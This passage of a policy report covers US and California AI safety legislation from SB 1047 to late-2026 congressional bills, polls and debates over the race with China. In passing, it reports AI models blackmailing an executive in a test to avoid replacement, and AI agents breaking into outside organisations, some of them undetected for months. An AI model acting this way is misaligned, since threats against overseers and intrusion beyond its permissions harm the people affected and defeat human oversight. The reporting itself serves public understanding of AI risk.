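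The objection about open models had more substance, because a company can't recall copies of a model that it has published for anyone to download. The sponsors answered that the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. Their explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said companies could still release models openly after testing them for highly hazardous capabilities. Anyone who modified a model, spending more than $10 million and using enough computing power, would become responsible for the new version.

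But the original developer still had to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications. Suppose a company releases a model that refuses to help with pathogens, and someone else removes that safeguard for $500. The company would have had to consider this possibility before release, and it might not have been able to release the model openly if the model was dangerous enough without the safeguard. Supporters would say this was the bill's purpose. Li could fairly answer that universities would lose access to the model too.

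Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to veto the bill. They argued that tests for catastrophic risks were too immature to write into law and that the bill neglected misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Wiener said he would welcome a federal law. But he said Congress was slow to regulate technology and California had a responsibility to act in the meantime. The bill did not prescribe any particular test but required developers to consider industry practice and official guidance, both of which could improve.

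The complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms is weaker. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, on subjects such as deepfakes, so such talk evidently didn't stop California from legislating on present harms in 2024. One session in one state isn't enough to show whether it does so in general.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics of AI regulation warn of regulatory capture, in which the rules end up serving the industry instead of the public. In their account, a large company announces that its technology could be catastrophic and asks for regulation. The resulting rules require lawyers, testers and auditors, which the company can easily afford but a start-up can't. The regulator also has to ask the company how its models work, so the company helps write the next set of rules. Ng had already accused large companies of exaggerating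 the danger for this reason.

Wiener replied that most start-ups would be exempt. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a developer that spent $100 million or so on training would pay about 5% more, while one that spent $20 million would pay nothing. The other good reply is that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, and companies don't usually lobby against a law that would protect them from competition.

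An industry can also capture the process by weakening a law it dislikes, and Anthropic's success in getting amendments could count as a mild example. But if supporting a law and weakening it both count as capture, almost any bill that companies have discussed with legislators will qualify. A better test is whether a particular change protected the public or only the company. Limiting the penalties that could be imposed before any harm occurred helped developers and may have won the bill votes, but it is hard to see how it made anyone else safer.

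### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom rejected the view that there is "no problem here to solve" and said a California-only approach may well be justified, but he objected to this bill on three main grounds.

Newsom's first objection was that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism because the bill's dollar threshold was fixed. If the cost of matching a given model halved every year, a model that cost $400 million in 2025 could be matched for $100 million in 2027, and the bill would not cover the newer model. But this is a reason to regulate more models, and extending the bill's duties to smaller developers would have added to Newsom's other concern, that the bill would curtail innovation.

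Newsom also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is close to Ng's argument about motors, and it works well for biased hiring software, where the harm depends on an employer using it. It works much less well for the harms the bill listed. Someone building a biological weapon would not declare a high-risk use, and rules that applied only to deployment would have missed the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, which happened during a developer's own testing.

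His third ground was that any law should rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI systems and capabilities were developing. In September 2024 the evidence for catastrophic harm was mostly laboratory tests and expert opinion, and a governor could reasonably hesitate to impose liability on that basis. But the audits, test records and incident reports required by SB 1047 would have produced some of the evidence he lacked. He also did not say how much evidence would be enough, even though he agreed that the state must not wait for a catastrophe.

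Newsom may have had reasons beyond those he stated. He opened his veto message by pointing out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he had said publicly that month that he feared a "chilling effect" on the industry. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, cited the same figure in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), arguing that the concentration of companies in California made the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

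### A lighter law in 2025

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would work with outside experts on a better approach. The group's leaders included Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who led the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, at the time. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out the following June. Industry Insider's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits* lists the report's main principles as transparency, reducing risk, monitoring models after release and basing policy on evidence. Although Li had opposed the bill, the group also urged early action where harm might be irreversible.

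Wiener used the report to write a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small fraction of what SB 1047 allowed. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) says the duties California imposes on frontier developers are "focused largely" on public reporting.

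SB 53 became less demanding still as it moved through the legislature. A California Assembly analysis lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, including removing the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. An earlier Assembly analysis stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

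Two of Newsom's three objections also apply to SB 53. It covers only models above a computing threshold and takes little account of where people use them. He could reasonably reply that a poorly targeted law does less damage when it mainly requires companies to publish documents. SB 53 does answer his third objection, about evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting early risks entrenching bad rules and waiting risks serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies manage and disclose their risks while the state checks their claims and gathers evidence for later rules.

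### Audits and the off switch return

Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state certify independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both and called for mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California would be adding its own rules while national and international standards were still developing.

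Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, so OpenAI's support did not commit it to much. An audit can even reduce a company's legal liability. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required an audit every year.

Nine days later Newsom ordered officials to bring both laws into effect sooner and to advise him on stricter ones. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The ideas he wanted examined included a "kill switch" for frontier models. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that this revisits the shutdown requirement in the bill he had vetoed.

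In November, officials and four outside experts published recommendations that go further than SB 1047 in several respects. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives the details.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Recommendations (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No such duty | Large developers must demonstrate the ability, and the state can order a shutdown |
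| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 53 counts loss of control as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, but an agent could break into another company's computers without injuring anyone. Newsom's order asked for a wider definition, which would include the Hugging Face attack, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. SB 1047's definition included a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It did not require an injury, though lawyers could have disputed whether the break-in met the risk condition.

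A kill switch would not have solved the problem in the cases that went undetected for months, because someone has to notice a model misbehaving before turning it off. Auditors with regular access might notice sooner. But they need to be independent, and a METR employee told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies keep working with them. The experts suggested the state could assign auditors itself and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence.

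This is a more plausible form of regulatory capture than the one critics described in 2024, because companies would choose and pay their own auditors. Officials, company staff and outside experts also come from a small pool of people. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report, now works at Anthropic, and an adviser on *Trust but Verify* has moved to OpenAI. These moves make rules on auditors' independence more important, though they don't show that either man shaped his advice to suit a future employer.

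### What changed

The design of the rules best explains why Newsom signed SB 53. By the time he signed it in 2025, the bill no longer included the audits, the shutdown duty or the large penalties. The incidents he cited in his later order had not yet happened. Company positions had changed less than the rules had. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but it had already accepted the amended SB 1047. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let developers satisfy the state's rules by following federal or European ones.

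New evidence mattered more in 2026. In his order, Newsom cites the incidents as a reason for going further, and he now favours duties he rejected when the danger was mostly hypothetical. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also called for mandatory national rules. That made it easier to argue for strict regulation, though a single national law could also spare the company from following different rules in every state.

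Newsom's incentives had changed too. In 2024 he had to decide whether a bill would become law, and he would have been blamed if companies had left the state. In November 2026 he was publishing advice for others to act on. CalMatters reports that he is widely expected to run for president, and *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) contrasts his proposals with Donald Trump's willingness to let companies regulate themselves. He may well be sincere, but endorsing a kill switch now carries much less risk for him than signing one into law would have in 2024. The decision to sign such a law would fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America,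 2026).

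## The US Congress and the White House, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also told governments to be suspicious when a large AI company asks for safety rules, since the rules might mainly protect the company from competitors. He acknowledged that safety concerns still mattered but wanted leaders to focus on growth.

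The Trump administration has mostly kept to that ranking, even against members of its own party. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader to oppose a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator. The bill would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California's SB 53 does. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee had approved the bill without dissent, and that it died in the Senate after the letter.

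### A hearing about China

Some members of Congress were already more worried than the White House about losing control of AI. On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead, and several members asked about this risk (transcript in *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies on AI policy, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

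Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people know it is safe. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude, working for a fictional company, tried to blackmail the executive who was about to replace it. Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better". Another Republican, Dusty Johnson, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

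Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter report from that week, called the members' awareness "unthinkable just months ago". But the bills the committee's leaders were promoting that day would have banned Chinese models from federal agencies and made advanced chips easier to track. Krishnamoorthi was still working on his AGI safety bill. Only 16 members attended, all from a committee focused on China, so the hearing is weak evidence about Congress as a whole.

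### Classifying the whole of Congress

In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026) tried to cover every member of Congress using AI models to do the research, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. Claude searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how much competition with China drove their views.

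Claude could not find a substantial statement about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roe counted "roughly 20" who took AGI seriously and named 21 of them: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. By Roe's descriptions, 14 of the 21 showed at least some concern about safety. The other seven, six of them Republicans, were mainly or only worried about losing a race to China. A politician who believes AGI is coming may therefore want to reach it first rather than want safety rules.

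Most members who discussed AI, including members of both parties, considered relations with China, and the most conservative were more likely to treat China as the only thing that mattered. The members who scored highest on existential risk were mostly Democrats, though Roe says the plot of those scores "looks mostly like noise".

Roe checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but the count of 21 is probably too low. The list omits the Democrat Ritchie Torres, who called at the June hearing for the United States to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, arguing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the century's superpower. The 151 silent members may also have had opinions that nobody asked them to state.

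Around June 2026, a journalist at the news site NOTUS sorted 256 members of Congress by hand, based on their statements and bills, and found a much sharper party split than Roe did. In *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats generally critical. Both studies can be right, because Roe asked whether members took AGI seriously, while NOTUS often classified them by whether they wanted more safeguards or less regulation. Local and state officials had shown the same pattern.

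NOTUS also emailed every member to check the labels, and anxious Democratic press officers started calling. Representative Dave Min had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if politicians did not deal with AI's effects. After the email, he sent a statement that also praised AI's exciting innovations, and the journalist moved him from "critical" to "mixed". She had to move about a dozen Democrats this way. Their offices plainly did not want voters or donors to see them as opponents of AI, though some of the members may have had balanced views.

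### September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI would kill everyone at ">10% within the next decade", according to The Indian Express.

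Hubinger's estimate was high but not unheard of. Nearly half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had given 10% or more, though with no time limit. Congress had largely ignored those figures for almost three years. An insider's resignation had far more effect, coming two months after AI agents had attacked a real company.

Four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk said they agreed.

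Dozens of members of Congress called for action that week, most of them Democrats. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, proposed a new federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff."

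The House had only four working days left before members went home to campaign for the November midterm elections. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut". Many Democrats were already talking about taking up AI in 2027.

President Donald Trump rejected the warnings. On 10 September he told reporters that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and worried instead about failing to "win AI". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that on the same day he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Trump went further than Vance, who had ranked safety below growth without disputing the danger.

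Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, objected mainly to moving too fast. He said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He wanted members to meet the heads of the AI companies first.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an anonymous ranking member, the senior Democrat on a House committee, who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker said that, in their experience, people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The civil servants interviewed before ChatGPT had feared this reaction. The ranking member still supported a special committee on AI, because it would be a waste for their own staff to spend time learning about the subject when such a committee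 could "do that work for me".

Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, questioned Coxon's motives. They shared posts asking whether he was working with non-profits that fund liberal causes and warn about extinction, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Coordination with the non-profits would have had little bearing on whether he was right, and Cruz was backing a bill on catastrophic risks at the time.

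On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on managing the danger from AI. The voluntary accord relies mostly on steps such as internal and external safety audits. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it leaves room for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves. Two weeks before signing, he had called the danger a hoax. He may have been responding more to public alarm than to any new belief about the risk.

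### What the public wanted

A poll for Politico showed how widespread that alarm was. Public First, a British polling firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Answer | All | Trump voters, 2024 | Harris voters, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
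| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 31% | 40% | 28% |

These answers can't be compared with the researchers' percentages, because one person's "moderate risk" might be 2% and another's 40%. The pollsters also asked at the height of the news coverage. Trump's voters were about evenly divided over a pause, though, so a Republican who broke with him on AI would not necessarily be going against voters at home.

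The public also worried about more than extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A computer scientist at the university said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

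### The race with China

Speaker Johnson's objection, in its full form, is that regulation would make the United States lose its lead in AI, and that losing the lead would be more dangerous than anything the regulation would prevent. Safety advocates in Washington need to answer this objection most, because it doesn't assume that the danger from AI is small.

Members and witnesses at the June 2025 hearing made most of this argument. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, said the future balance of power could depend on who leads in AI, and that the American lead was "under relentless pressure". Mahnken thought the country could lose that lead by worrying too much and slowing down. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risks, so China would not slow down too. A Chinese victory would give an authoritarian government the most powerful technology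 in the world.

Someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe can make the same argument. Clark told the committee that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had the same risks as American ones but lacked the safeguards that Anthropic and others add. If Chinese developers are less careful, the world may be safer with American companies ahead.

The strength of the argument depends on how much a rule slows American companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 4% if the United States leads without safety rules, 2% if it leads with them, and 10% if China leads. Without rules, China has a 20% chance of taking the lead, and the overall risk is 5.2%. If the rules raise China's chance to 30%, the overall risk falls to 4.4%, so the rules are worth having. At 40%, the overall risk is the same with or without them, and above 40% they increase it. A legislator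 who also fears Chinese dominance for reasons other than catastrophe would reject the rules well before that point.

At the hearing, Dusty Johnson asked how substantial the risk was that getting safety right would hold the country back. Clark said he had seen no trade-off so far, and Mahnken said that too much emphasis on safety would "absolutely" reduce speed, but nobody estimated by how much. Politicians often use the argument that safety measures slow development against both a duty to publish a safety plan and a pause. It is far stronger against a pause, which would stop development altogether, whereas publishing a plan would presumably take up a few employees' time.

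#### Safety as a condition of leadership

Clark replied that safety helps a country win. He compared AI to cars, which people buy partly because they have seat belts and airbags, and argued that trustworthy American systems would sell better abroad than Chinese ones. He also said that nobody would want a model to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. His company sells AI and advertises its caution, so this argument serves its interests. The argument is only partly true. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't make up invoices, but they have much less reason to pay for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, because most of that benefit goes to other people.

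Beall's version was better suited to an audience of China hawks. He argued that weak oversight of nuclear power had led to an accident, then to an overreaction that left the country short of nuclear energy when AI companies needed electricity. He said modest federal rules now might prevent something similar in AI. He simplifies the history, but a politician can accept his reasoning without caring about extinction.

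#### Slowing China down

Beall also pointed out that a race depends on relative speed. The United States could spend some time on safety and keep its lead if it slowed China by the same amount, mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips. Clark agreed that the competition "fundamentally runs on compute".

The administration has not always put the US lead over China in AI first. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of these had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. One argument for selling chips is that it keeps Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers. But an official who approves those sales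 and then opposes an incident-reporting rule because of the race with China needs to explain the inconsistency. Speaker Johnson has been more consistent, since he supports tighter chip restrictions.

#### Shared risk, and an agreement

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of their AI systems, and whether a loss of control by any country could create an independent AI that everyone would have to deal with. If it could, winning the race would not make Americans safe, and the Chinese government would have its own reasons to be careful. This is a better argument for an international agreement than for a domestic law, because American rules can't stop a Chinese laboratory from making a mistake.

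Beall described two races. One is the ordinary contest with China for money and military strength, which he wanted the United States to win. The other is the race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He proposed a narrow discussion with Beijing about limits on superintelligence, provided each side could verify what the other was doing. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, wanted something like the Geneva Conventions for the most extreme uses of AI.

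Mahnken told Moulton that the world was very far from such an agreement because nobody knew how AI would develop. Verification is the hardest part. Inspectors could count large data centres, and the chip-tracking bills that the committee supported would help locate the chips, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending videos. In September 2026, after talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and further discussions. That is a start, but the channel doesn't let either government see what the other is building.

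Voters may care less about the AI race than their leaders assume. Politico's pollsters surveyed people in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany as well as the United States. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian news report, majorities in several of the six countries thought it acceptable for their own country to fall behind in AI if that meant a safer approach. However, that answer is easier to give in a country that is already behind, as most of the six are.

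### Counting concern in the next Congress

By November, far more members had spoken about catastrophic risk. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) announced a public tracker that gives each member of the next Congress a letter grade. Members with an A or B count as taking the risk seriously, and 42 of the 100 senators and 120 of the 435 House members received one of those grades. Claude assigned all the initial grades, then Amram checked nearly every senator's grade and changed a few, but checked the House less thoroughly.

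It is tempting to say that concern rose from 21 members in January to 162 in November. The two counts measure different things:

- Roe looked for members who took AGI seriously, including seven who were mainly worried about China. Amram looked for members who took catastrophic risk seriously, which a member can do without believing that AGI is near.
- Roe studied the Congress sitting in January 2026. Amram included people elected in November and left out those who lost or retired.
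- Roe had GPT-4o score what Claude found on the web. Amram had Claude assign grades under different criteria, corrected some by hand, and also collected posts from X, where many members reacted to Coxon.

Members had also said much more by November. A senator who privately worried about AI in January but had never mentioned it would have counted as silent in Roe's study, and one post in September could have earned the same senator a B. Some of the increase must be real, since dozens of members called for action after Coxon's warning and few had done so before, but the two studies don't show how large it was. Applying Amram's grading to statements made before September would give a much better estimate.

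A politician with a B in the tracker hasn't promised to vote for any bill. A commenter on Roe's post who works in policy warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Every bill has flaws, so there is always a respectable reason to vote no. Gavin Newsom did much the same when he vetoed SB 1047.

Votes can also be a misleading guide to lawmakers' views on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators could have voted that way to protect children, musicians or states' rights, so the result doesn't necessarily show near-unanimous support for regulating AI. NOTUS suggests that the proposed ban had become so unpopular that Republican senators had almost no choice. Congress has not yet held a comparable vote on a bill about catastrophic risk, so for most members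 the only evidence of their views on it is their statements.

### Which bills have moved

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists more than a dozen AI proposals. The table shows the five most directly related to catastrophic risk.

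| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced models | Introduced in September 2025 and sent to committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits and incident reports, and let the government suspend work that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July 2026, now under revision |
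| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Make developers keep the ability to shut their systems down | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new agency exists | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Senate bill on catastrophic risks | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Have developers test models with government experts | Senators were still drafting it in September 2026 |

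The FRONTIER Act has changed most since the election, and the main dispute is over preemption, or whether federal law should override state laws such as SB 53. The version introduced in July would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. On 19 November Lori Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her outline would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build better AI. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

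Losing him could hurt the bill more than it helps. Many technology companies want a single set of national rules, and some Republicans might accept federal audits in exchange. Supporters of state laws argue that a weak federal law with full preemption would leave the country with less protection than California already has. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against an earlier House draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

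Bills on related subjects have got further. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting rules and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The leaders of both parties in the House also support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, after a scandal at Nvidia raised suspicions about sales to China. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* found that most of the 147 AI-related enactments it counted between January 2020 and March 2025 came from defence authorisation acts. The permitting and export measures have obvious supporters in people with high electricity bills and people who fear China, whereas no group of voters would notice the benefits of a law on loss of control next year.

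The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will expire. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but the question combined the two, so the result doesn't measure how many voters were thinking about catastrophe. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by members of both parties. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in the House.

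Democrats have yet to agree on what to pass or who should write it. Sanders wants a ban on superintelligence, while others want testing and incident reports. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI committee because it would take work away from their own committees. In the Senate, Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Amram's tracker gives Schumer a B and Van Hollen an A.

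Party control won't be enough to pass most bills either, because Democrats will have 56 senators and overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes. At least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, so even with every Democrat in favour, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

Much therefore depends on Trump. Amram thinks he could change his mind if enough of the public wanted him to, because he has never been strongly attached to particular policies. Some evidence supports this, since Trump had spoken in favour of kill switches before September and signed the accord after dismissing the danger. But in the legislative framework it sent to Congress in March, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Associated Press summarises the framework's aims as protecting children, holding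 down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI, all of which a bill could meet without mentioning catastrophic risk.
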